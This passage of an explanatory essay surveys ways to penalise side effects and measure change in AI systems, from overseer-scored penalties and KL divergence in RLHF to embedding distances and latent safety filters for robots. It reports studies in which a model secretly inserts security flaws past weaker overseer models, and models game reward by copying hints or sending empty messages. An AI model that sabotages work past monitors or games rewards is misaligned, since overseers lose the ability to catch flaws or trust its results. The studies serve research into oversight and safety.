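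Alamdari and colleagues also show that an agent's behaviour depends on how it combines the prospects of other agents. In their example, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each has to walk to wherever the last one left it. An agent that maximises the others' average prospects leaves the doll close to most of them. One that protects whoever would be worst off puts it where the longest walk is as short as possible. One that is penalised for losses but gets no credit for improvements leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

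The method requires information about what other agents value, and Alamdari and colleagues don't try to solve how to get it. They also point out that different agents may measure rewards on very different scales. If the neighbour's loss of 20 is in one unit and the robot's loss of 1 per step is in another, the coefficients have to convert between them. Combining different people's judgments raises further problems. A designer could also choose a negative coefficient and make an agent that deliberately reduces what someone can do.

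In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman avoid needing to know others' rewards by projecting some of the agent's own rewards onto them. The agent estimates how well another agent is doing from the reward it would itself receive if the two swapped places. This can work between similar agents, but a delivery robot that doesn't eat would predict no loss from swapping places with someone whose vegetable garden was ruined.

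### Scores from overseers

For a language model that edits software, nobody has a complete list of states from which to calculate what remains achievable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces its Q-values with scores from any source. The sources, called overseers, can be smaller language models, simple rules or estimates of uncertainty. The penalty for action a is

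Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system chooses the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own score. The result is a measure of lost options only if the overseers happen to judge options. Otherwise, it measures how differently they rate the action and the default.

The method then adjusts λ after each action:

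new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ measures how bad the outcome was on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average loss the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one violation, which is how the method keeps violations to about one action in twenty.

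Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions

average loss ≤ α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the system always chooses the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the extra term is 11/T. That is about 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 1 point after 1,100.

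The proof assumes that the default action never causes a loss and that the system learns the loss after every action. Limited delays and random errors in reporting the loss weaken the bound only a little. The proof also assumes that every other action changes at least one overseer's score. If every overseer scores a harmful action the same as the default, Δ is zero and no value of λ can prevent the action. A small difference in scores may require a very large λ. If a harmful action exceeds the default by 0.8 on the main agent's score, λ has to be 2 when Δ is 0.4, and 80 when Δ is 0.01.

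Like AUP, the method penalises any change. An overseer that considers an action much safer than the default adds as much to the penalty as one that considers it much more dangerous.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, and the least thorough served as the default. About half the time, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in its most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed each patch. Each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project.

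| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, which a fixed λ chosen in advance could not be expected to do. It also coped with a sudden change in a test with a 5% target, when the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through. During the 80% phase, the method let through flawed patches 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a system in which overseers voted and the passing score was adjusted automatically.

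Meeting a target doesn't mean the target was a good one. Compared with always using the default, the 5% setting solved seven more problems and let through 15 patches with security flaws, a trade few software companies would accept.

The overseers' scores and the loss also depend on someone's values. In a second test, Overman and Bayati used text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which are labelled for 13 kinds of ethical violation. They had five overseers watch for harm, dishonesty, threats to autonomy, unfairness and breaches of trust. In one game, the violation rate was 10.9% with a target of 10%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. A delivery robot using the same method could trample the neighbour's vegetables every day and still report no violations if neither its overseers nor its loss covered gardens.

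Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average over time. The weight λ rises only after a loss, which is too late if the first loss is catastrophic.

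## Measuring change to a model's behaviour

An impact penalty measures what an agent does to the world. Developers of language models more often penalise change in the model itself, by comparing the probabilities it gives to possible answers with the probabilities an earlier version gave them.

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores always contain errors, partly because data are limited and people's judgments are biased. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, say the penalty is mainly meant to limit the consequences of these errors. If the language model keeps writing the kind of text that the reward model learned from, the scores should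 be roughly right.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r is the reward model's score. π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence. The reference is often the model after supervised training on example answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with π as its first argument and π_ref as its second. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

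A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the expected divergences at each token add up to the divergence for the whole answer. A program can estimate the total from the probabilities both models output, so nobody has to judge how different two answers are.

### Two changes with the same divergence

Suppose a model that manages hospital equipment takes a catastrophic action once in a million decisions, and training raises this to 1%. The divergence is

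0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

Now suppose the model begins half its emails with "Hi" and half with "Hello", and training raises the share of "Hi" to 70%:

0.7 · ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.082 nats

Both changes receive the same penalty, even though the second only alters some greetings. At a thousand decisions a day, the first takes the hospital from about one catastrophe every three years to ten a day.

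The formula contains only probabilities, so units can't distort this measure in the way they distorted the tidying robot's. It also leaves out what an action does, so a brilliant idea that the reference model almost never produces incurs the same penalty as an equally rare catastrophe. *CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that the penalty preserved a model's factual accuracy and its calibration (how well its confidence matched its accuracy), but limited its gains in mathematics by discouraging steps that were unlikely under the reference model.

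Some other measures, such as total variation distance, do worse on this example. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event, which is 0.01 for the catastrophe and 0.2 for the greeting. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) defend KL divergence on similar grounds in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They add that if the reference policy never takes an action, no policy at a finite KL divergence from it can take that action either.

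Equal divergence also doesn't mean that training is equally likely to produce the two changes. The best policy under the penalised objective is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

so training to the optimum multiplies the odds between two options by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. The greeting needs a reward advantage of only 0.85β to reach 70%, while the catastrophe needs 9.2β to reach 1%. The penalty therefore gives real protection against small scoring errors. But the protection gives way quickly, because an advantage of 14β makes the catastrophe more likely than not.

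### How much a policy changes, and in which direction

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, replaces the reward model. An answer earns 1 if the check accepts it and 0 otherwise. The paper defines a hack as a wrong answer that the check accepts.

Suppose training starts at the reference model, a share p₀ of that model's answers pass the check, and training follows the slope of the penalised objective exactly. Then the divergence D never exceeds (1 − p₀)/β, and the probability of a hack never differs from the reference's by more than √(D/2). If p₀ is 60% and β is 5, D is at most 0.08 nats and hacks can become at most 20 percentage points more common. With the same p₀ and a β of 0.1, D can reach 4 nats. The second limit is then 1.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't change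 by more than 1.

However tight the limit, the penalty "bounds how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change", they write. They also argue that no controller relying on the check alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. They imagine two tasks with the same check and the same reference model, where every accepted answer that is correct in one task is a hack in the other. Training runs the same way in both, so whatever reduces hacks in the first reduces correct answers in the second.

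This result is about guarantees, and a penalty may still work well on a particular task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, suggests that the harm a faulty check does in practice depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error.

Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules. Their check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that got only those two right, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When Moya and colleagues also audited about a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. The audits supplied information about which answers were right, which neither the check nor a divergence provides.

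### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can earn a huge reward with almost no divergence from the reference model if the rewards of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. For any reward target and any divergence limit, however small, some policy then exceeds the target while staying within the limit. Such a policy nearly always behaves like the reference model but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score.

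Suppose the chance that a reference answer scores above t is 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in a light-tailed one. A policy raises that chance to 1/t:

| Score t | New chance of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 nats | 1.00 nats |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 1.5 in the heavy-tailed case and about 1 in the light-tailed case. With heavy tails, the same gain requires less divergence from the reference as the answers get more extreme. The first row is the hospital example, in which a one-in-a-million probability rises to 1%. If the enormous scores are errors, the policy's answers are on average no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops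 being a good one when it becomes a target.

Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that this isn't what usually goes wrong today. The scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Capping rewards would prevent the problem, but it would also give a share-trading agent, for example, no incentive to avoid huge losses. Light tails don't guarantee good results either, because the theorem that says they help assumes that errors are independent of an answer's true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

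### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose changing both what the penalty compares and how. In one example, a program gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and its reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patients' health. The program learns to give slightly less insulin than the base policy, their term for the reference. The two policies' actions remain similar, but the shortfalls accumulate until glucose levels are far outside the healthy range.

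They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence

χ²(μ ‖ μ_base) = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

For the two-outcome examples, this gives about 100 for the catastrophe and 0.16 for the greeting. The penalty uses the square root, so it is 25 times as large for the catastrophe as for the greeting.

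This choice has a theorem behind it. Let r be the correlation between the reward used in training and the true reward, in the situations that the base policy visits. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( training gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

With r = 0.8, a policy at a χ² of 0.16 has certainly improved on the base policy if its training reward has risen by more than 0.24 standard deviations. At a χ² of 100, the training reward would have to rise by more than 6 standard deviations for us to be certain of improvement.

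Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
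| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. For insulin, nearly all of the difference came from comparing occupancy, and little came from the choice of divergence. For the language model, the two comparisons are equivalent because each conversation is a single answer, and the advantage of χ² is smaller than the variation between runs with KL. The results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers report the best weight for each, and a designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the weight that way. *SpatialThinker* (2025) found that a model answering questions about images did best with a KL penalty, and that χ² did worse than no penalty on several kinds of question.

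Chi-squared divergence penalizes previously rare behaviour more heavily, but it doesn't measure consequences either. Raising the probability of a harmless greeting from one in a million to 1% scores 100, while raising the probability of a catastrophic action from 50% to 70% scores 0.16.

A measure of change can take meaning into account by assigning a distance to each pair of words. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves and takes the lowest total that turns one distribution into the other. If "kitten" is 0.1 from "cat" and "table" is 1 from "cat", moving half the probability from "cat" to "kitten" gives 0.05, while moving it to "table" gives 0.5. KL divergence ignores how similar the words are. In the paper's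 tests, models trained with the Wasserstein distance outperformed models trained with KL. But Na and colleagues describe the distances between words as "user-defined", and distances based on closeness in meaning would treat replacing "milligrams" with "grams" as a small change, the same weakness as with edible and poisonous mushrooms.

### The reference model as a standard

Each of these penalties is zero when the model behaves exactly like the reference, so whoever picks the reference treats its behaviour as an acceptable starting point. If the hospital's reference model took the catastrophic action 1% of the time, training that cut this to one in a million would incur a penalty of 0.010 nats. In a simplified model of training with noisy rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the KL term pulls the share of bad answers towards the reference's share, upwards if it is lower and downwards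 if it is higher. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on an imperfect reward does worse than the base policy. Under this definition, a policy that merely keeps the base policy's faults isn't hacking.

A perfect reward model doesn't remove the reference's influence. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show this for choices between two answers. Suppose 60% of people would rather a model suggested coffee than tea, and the reference suggests coffee 10% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model suggests coffee with probability

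(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14%

Chi-squared and other divergences in the same family leave a similar bias. Whether a model should give each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it is a value judgment. Doing so seems fair when the question is which drink to choose, but less fair when someone asks for advice about mixing cleaning products.

Removing the reference was difficult. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, one model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was about 2,300, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. They attribute this to the vast number of meaningless answers that the reward model can't score sensibly. Their final method still uses the reference to decide which answers count as meaningful, and it matches people's preferences only among answers to which the reference gives a high enough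 probability.

Other developers update the reference during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes periodically replacing it with the current model, which keeps each change small without tying the model to its starting point. But small changes can add up. Suppose training raised the probability of the hospital's catastrophic action from one in a million to 1% in fourteen steps, each multiplying it by the same factor of just under two. The KL divergence would be less than 0.002 nats for each step and less than 0.004 for all the steps together, but 0.082 if measured directly from the original model. With a true metric, the triangle inequality would prevent the steps from adding up to less than the direct distance.

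### Leaving values to the reward

Defenders of the KL penalty can reply that the reward is meant to account for catastrophes, while the penalty is only meant to stop training from optimising the reward too far. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains this division by treating the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards producing only its highest-scoring answer, which would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect.

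This argument is convincing when the reward is right about what matters. If the hospital's catastrophic action gets a very low reward, training makes it rarer, and it doesn't matter that the divergence counts it the same as a greeting. But Kwa and colleagues said the penalty was meant to limit the harm when the reward is wrong. If the reward model mistakenly scores the catastrophe highly, only the penalty discourages it, and the penalty reflects harm only insofar as the reference model happens to give the harmful action a low probability.

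That low probability may be unreliable too. Cohen and colleagues point out that a reference model only imitates people, and in unfamiliar situations a careful imitator can't rule out actions that people would never take. If the reference gives such an action a probability of 1%, a policy that copies the reference has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

They tested how a trained model might exploit this. A language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its divergence budget was fixed at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to send empty messages, because the student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, since empty messages are easy to predict once they have become a pattern. With 10 nats, the teacher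 still often sent empty messages. That budget is enough for a model to always do something that the reference model does in one of 22,000 conversations. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher 85% of the time against the 10-nat version and 89% against the 20-nat version.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a more cautious imitator. It uses several plausible accounts of how people behave, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and requests human help when the accounts differ. In theory, a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

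## Distances between a model's internal representations

KL divergence doesn't account for what a model's words or actions mean. Distances between representations, the vectors in which a trained model encodes its inputs, can capture some of that meaning. This is because models often learn to give related inputs nearby vectors without anyone listing which inputs are related.

Several AI safety methods use distances between these vectors. A monitor can flag an input as unfamiliar if its vector is far from those of the training data. A content filter can block a message whose vector is close to those of known harmful messages. Developers can train a language model to move its vectors for dangerous requests away from their old positions and keep its vectors for harmless requests where they were. A robot can treat a situation as hazardous if its vector is close to that of a known accident.

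The usual measures are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. It ignores length, so the distance between (1, 1) and (2, 2) is zero. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) points out that this is a weakness when length carries meaning.

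Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality, as the web page *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality* discusses. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two 45° steps add up to only 0.59. When all vectors have length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance (Bouhsine, 2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*), so the two measures rank pairs in the same order.

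### Rescaling a representation

Suppose a content filter stores the vector of a known harmful message, H = (1, 1), and compares two new messages with it, A = (1, −1) and B = (0, 1). Now shrink the second coordinate of every vector tenfold, and have the network's next layer multiply it by ten before using it. The network gives exactly the same output as before for every input, but the distances change:

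| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after | Euclidean before | Euclidean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A | 0 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.2 |
| H and B | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

By either measure, B is closer to H before the change and A is closer afterwards. A filter that blocks every message with a cosine above 0.5 would block only B before the change and only A after it.

The tidying robot's ranking reversed in the same way when its designer switched from metres to kilometres. In a model's internal representations, nobody chooses the unit, because the scale of each coordinate is a by-product of training. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that any invertible linear change of coordinates keeps the information in a representation but can alter the cosines between its vectors.

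Some losses train a model to move its internal vectors for dangerous requests away from their old values. If later layers ignore some coordinate, training can move the vectors a long way along it without changing what the model does. A large distance alone therefore doesn't show that the model has become safer.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) gave an early warning, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, that the cosine between two vectors can change while a model's predictions stay the same. They studied recommendation systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Suppose a user has the vector (3, 2) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 5 and 1. Dividing the films' second coordinates by 10 and multiplying the user's by 10 leaves the scores unchanged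 but raises the cosine between the films from 0 to 0.98.

Whether training leaves the coordinates free to be rescaled depends on what it penalises. If the loss depends only on the dot products, every rescaling that preserves them is equally good, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. Penalising the sizes of the user vectors and item vectors separately would remove this freedom, because shrinking one set enlarges the other and only one balance gives the lowest total penalty.

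Bouhsine accepts this result but blames the training method rather than cosine similarity. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, a model can't stretch one coordinate without changing those lengths, unless the vectors are specially arranged. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions. Bouhsine advises, "do not compute distances in a geometry you did not train for."

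This is sound advice for a filter that uses a model's final embeddings, since many embedding models train on normalised vectors. It is less useful for methods that measure distances between vectors in the middle of a network, where training often doesn't require normalisation. Bouhsine also acknowledges that several standard training techniques affect the scales inside deep networks in ways that are hard to trace.

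A designer can instead remove the effect of scale with a Mahalanobis distance whose weights come from the spread of the representations. The distance depends on which inputs the designer used to measure that spread, as with the tidying robot and the draughty house.

### What closeness between embeddings predicts

Even if a model's distances were not arbitrary, they might not reflect the differences that matter for a task. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested whether vectors that are close together are also useful for the same tasks. With four language models, they represented each sentence in three ways: by the average of its tokens' vectors, the vector of a special marker that stands for the whole sentence, and the vector of one random token. They compared the three versions on 216 tasks, from grammar to reasoning.

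In the models Electra and DeBERTa, the average vector and the marker's vector were almost at right angles but did about equally well on the tasks. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together but performed very differently. Nastase and Merlo trained a system to recognise the phrase structure of sentences from one type of vector and tested it on the others. For Electra, this worked even when the two types were nearly at right angles, so the vectors held the same information in the same form despite a cosine near zero.

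The study doesn't show that a content filter will fail, because it compares different vectors for the same sentence, while a filter compares vectors of the same kind for different sentences. But it undermines the assumption that two vectors share information if their cosine similarity is high and share little if it is low.

In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models on physical quantities, such as "2 meters" and "5 kilograms", where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They checked whether the cosines between the phrases' embeddings followed the physical differences. For example, "2 meters" should be closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The models got 68% of such comparisons right on average, where guessing would get 50%, and the best model scored 75%. Larger and newer models were not clearly better.

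In the two models examined most closely, "2.5 kilograms" was more similar to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms", apparently because the first two phrases both end in ".5 kilograms". For most of the models, cosine similarity correlated more strongly with shared characters than with closeness in magnitude (0.52 versus 0.03 for one model). A filter that used such distances to compare instructions for taking a medicine could rate a safe dose as similar to a fatal one.

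Opitz and Michail also trained a weight for each coordinate, in case the vectors contained the right information but weighted it badly. On phrases held back from this training, average accuracy rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%. Embedding models usually learn by contrastive training, which brings the vectors of similar texts together and pushes others apart. Bouhsine recommends forms of contrastive training that normalise the vectors, but Opitz and Michail's result implies a limit to what normalisation can achieve, because a well-defined cosine can still measure mostly wording.

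*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines from the language model BERT understated how similar people judged frequent words to be, and traced this to how often the words appeared in the training data. A filter with a single threshold could therefore be more likely to miss a resemblance when the words are common.

Developers can adjust cosines to match human ratings of similarity. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) adjusts them with a curve fitted to sentence pairs that people had rated. The adjusted scores correlate with the ratings at about 0.86. The threshold for "similar" is about 0.65, and 95% of the pairs that people rated highly similar score above it. The threshold is therefore based on human ratings, unlike a raw cosine. But the curve never reverses the order of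 two pairs, so if "2.5 kilograms" is closer to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms" before the adjustment, it can't be farther away afterwards.

### From camera images to a safety filter

Robot engineers have gone further than comparing vectors, by building whole safety systems on top of them. A latent safety filter applies reachability analysis, which finds the states from which a machine can still avoid failure, to a model's representations of camera images. Nakamura and colleagues built one for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles and must not spill the sweets. It has four parts:

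1. A world model, which is a network trained on recordings of the robot, encodes each camera image as a vector z, called a latent state. It also predicts the next latent state after any action.
2. People label recorded images as showing a failure or not. A classifier learns from these labels to give each latent state a number ℓ(z), positive for safe and negative for failure. This is the margin function.
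3. A reinforcement learning program practises inside the world model's predictions and estimates V(z), the worst margin the robot will face from z if it acts as safely as possible.
4. Before each action, the world model predicts the state it would lead to. If V there is at or below a threshold, a safety policy takes control.

The classifier's training loss is max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for a failure, where δ is a small positive number. Once a safe image scores above δ, this loss does not push its score any higher. The size of the margin therefore does not measure physical distance to a spill, but the filter still uses it by taking control when V falls to 0.3.

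A simulation with wooden blocks shows what the reachability step adds. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and could touch or tilt the red blocks as long as they didn't fall over. In one recording, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but V had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the rate of runs with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the rate of successful lifts from 64% to 80%.

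Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs with the real bag. The arm moved at random in 1,000, lifted the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled the sweets in 150. They then tested the filter on a robot that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. The robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often emptying most of the bag, and in 4 of 15 with it, losing a single sweet in three of those four. The filter didn't interfere with a robot that already lifted the bag well.

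The labels reflect a judgment that the size of a spill doesn't matter. A run counted as a violation "if even one Skittle falls out", so one sweet on the table gets the same label as a whole bag on the floor. This strict standard may be more appropriate for a laboratory than for a kitchen.

### A hazard defined by a photograph

The filter for the Skittles bag guards against only one kind of failure, and a new one would require new training. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user define the failure set by supplying a picture of what should not happen. The system encodes the picture as a vector and treats every state whose vector is similar enough to it as a failure:

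failure set = all states z for which cos( E(z), E(z_c) ) ≥ τ

Here z_c is the latent state of the user's picture, τ is the threshold, and E is a small extra network called a projector.

The projector was added because the world model's own vectors gave poor distances. In a simulation of a car that must avoid a place shown in a picture, a version without the projector classed 48% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 8% for the full system. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on pairs of images, with a similarity score for each pair calculated from the distance between the car's positions in the two images.

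In this experiment, the learned similarity was meant to reproduce an ordinary physical distance. Two images of the car in the same place get the highest similarity score even if the car faces opposite ways in them, which makes the target a pseudometric. Ignoring the heading is reasonable for deciding whether the car has reached the forbidden place, but the heading determines whether the car can still turn away. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the safety policy only the projected vectors, it kept the car safe from 50% of starting states, compared with 92% when it used the world model's full vectors.

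They set τ by conformal calibration, which uses examples to choose a threshold with an error rate of at most α. They label pairs of images as similar or not, compute the cosines of the similar pairs, and pick a τ that a share 1 − α of them reach. With 999 similar pairs and α = 0.1, τ is the 900th highest cosine. A new similar pair from the same source as the examples then has at least a 90% chance of counting as similar.

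Someone still has to say which pairs are similar. In the simulation, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the same filter with three different limits:

| Positions labelled similar if closer than | Car's average closest approach |
|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.38 m |
| 0.4 m | 0.48 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.57 m |

The car kept its distance as intended in each case, without any retraining. Overall, the adaptable filter kept the car safe for 92% of starting states, about the same as the 91% for a filter trained for a single fixed hazard.

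They also tested a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The user's picture showed chocolates in a part of the table where they should not go. In 30 replayed sweeps towards forbidden areas, fewer than 2% of the recorded states were inside the limit. When a picture showed a forbidden area between two others, the system also recognised it as forbidden, but three filters trained on fixed areas did not.

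A picture of chocolates on the left side of a table could mean "keep objects out of this area", "don't touch chocolates" or "don't let these two pieces get so close together". Goodman's complaint that similarity means little until someone specifies in what respect things are similar applies here. In AnySafe, training fixes that respect in advance, because the projector's training labels came from the positions of the objects. A user who wanted to protect the chocolates themselves could not express that by choosing a different picture.

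The calibration guarantee covers the similarity of pairs of images, not the chance that the robot enters the forbidden area. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that errors in V are small, and the system handles only images like those in the world model's training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The filter for the Skittles bag was trained only on red bags. When Nakamura and colleagues replayed a dangerous lift, it still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags look similar but are stiffer, which affects whether sweets fall out. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar objects but the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

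A method that treats latent states as dangerous when they are far from familiar ones can miss hazards, as Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their world model's training data contained no examples of a simulated car entering a certain hazard. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted state looked familiar because the model had replaced an unfamiliar outcome with one from its training data.

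Seo and colleagues judge the step that leads to a state as well as the state itself. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter that checked only whether predicted states were familiar recognised 56% of unsafe states. The filter based on disagreement recognised 95% and correctly classified 93% of safe states. In a simulated block-lifting task with 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the disagreement filter.

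Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal propose a more direct warning, which is the Euclidean distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one it encodes from the next camera image:

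e = ‖z − ẑ‖₂

where ẑ is the prediction. Their filter uses recent values of e to set a radius q, then looks for the lowest V anywhere in the norm ball of radius q around the next prediction. Large recent errors give a large ball, so the filter takes control earlier. In the slippery area it steered the car clear.

They also tested the new filter on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images reached the world model late, the new filter rescued at least twice as many failing throws as any of the three other filters. In simulations where the world model's predictions no longer matched the robot's observations, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often stopped the robot.

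Using distance to warn of the model's own mistakes requires fewer value judgments than using it to define harm, but the shape of the ball still depends on the scale of each latent coordinate. The largest radius was 2.0 in the simulated robot-arm task and 4.5 in the tomato experiment, and neither number has a physical meaning. A harmless change in lighting could produce a large error, while a crack in a vase might produce a tiny one.

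### Measuring excess caution

A safety filter that stops every action is safe but useless. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian introduced a way to measure how much of a filter's caution comes from the representation it uses in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026). They group recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken from similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

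Suppose one cell holds 90 safe actions, and another holds 10 safe actions and 1 unsafe one. The overlap is 10%, because 10 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 10 safe actions to refuse the unsafe one. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse if it refuses every recorded unsafe action.

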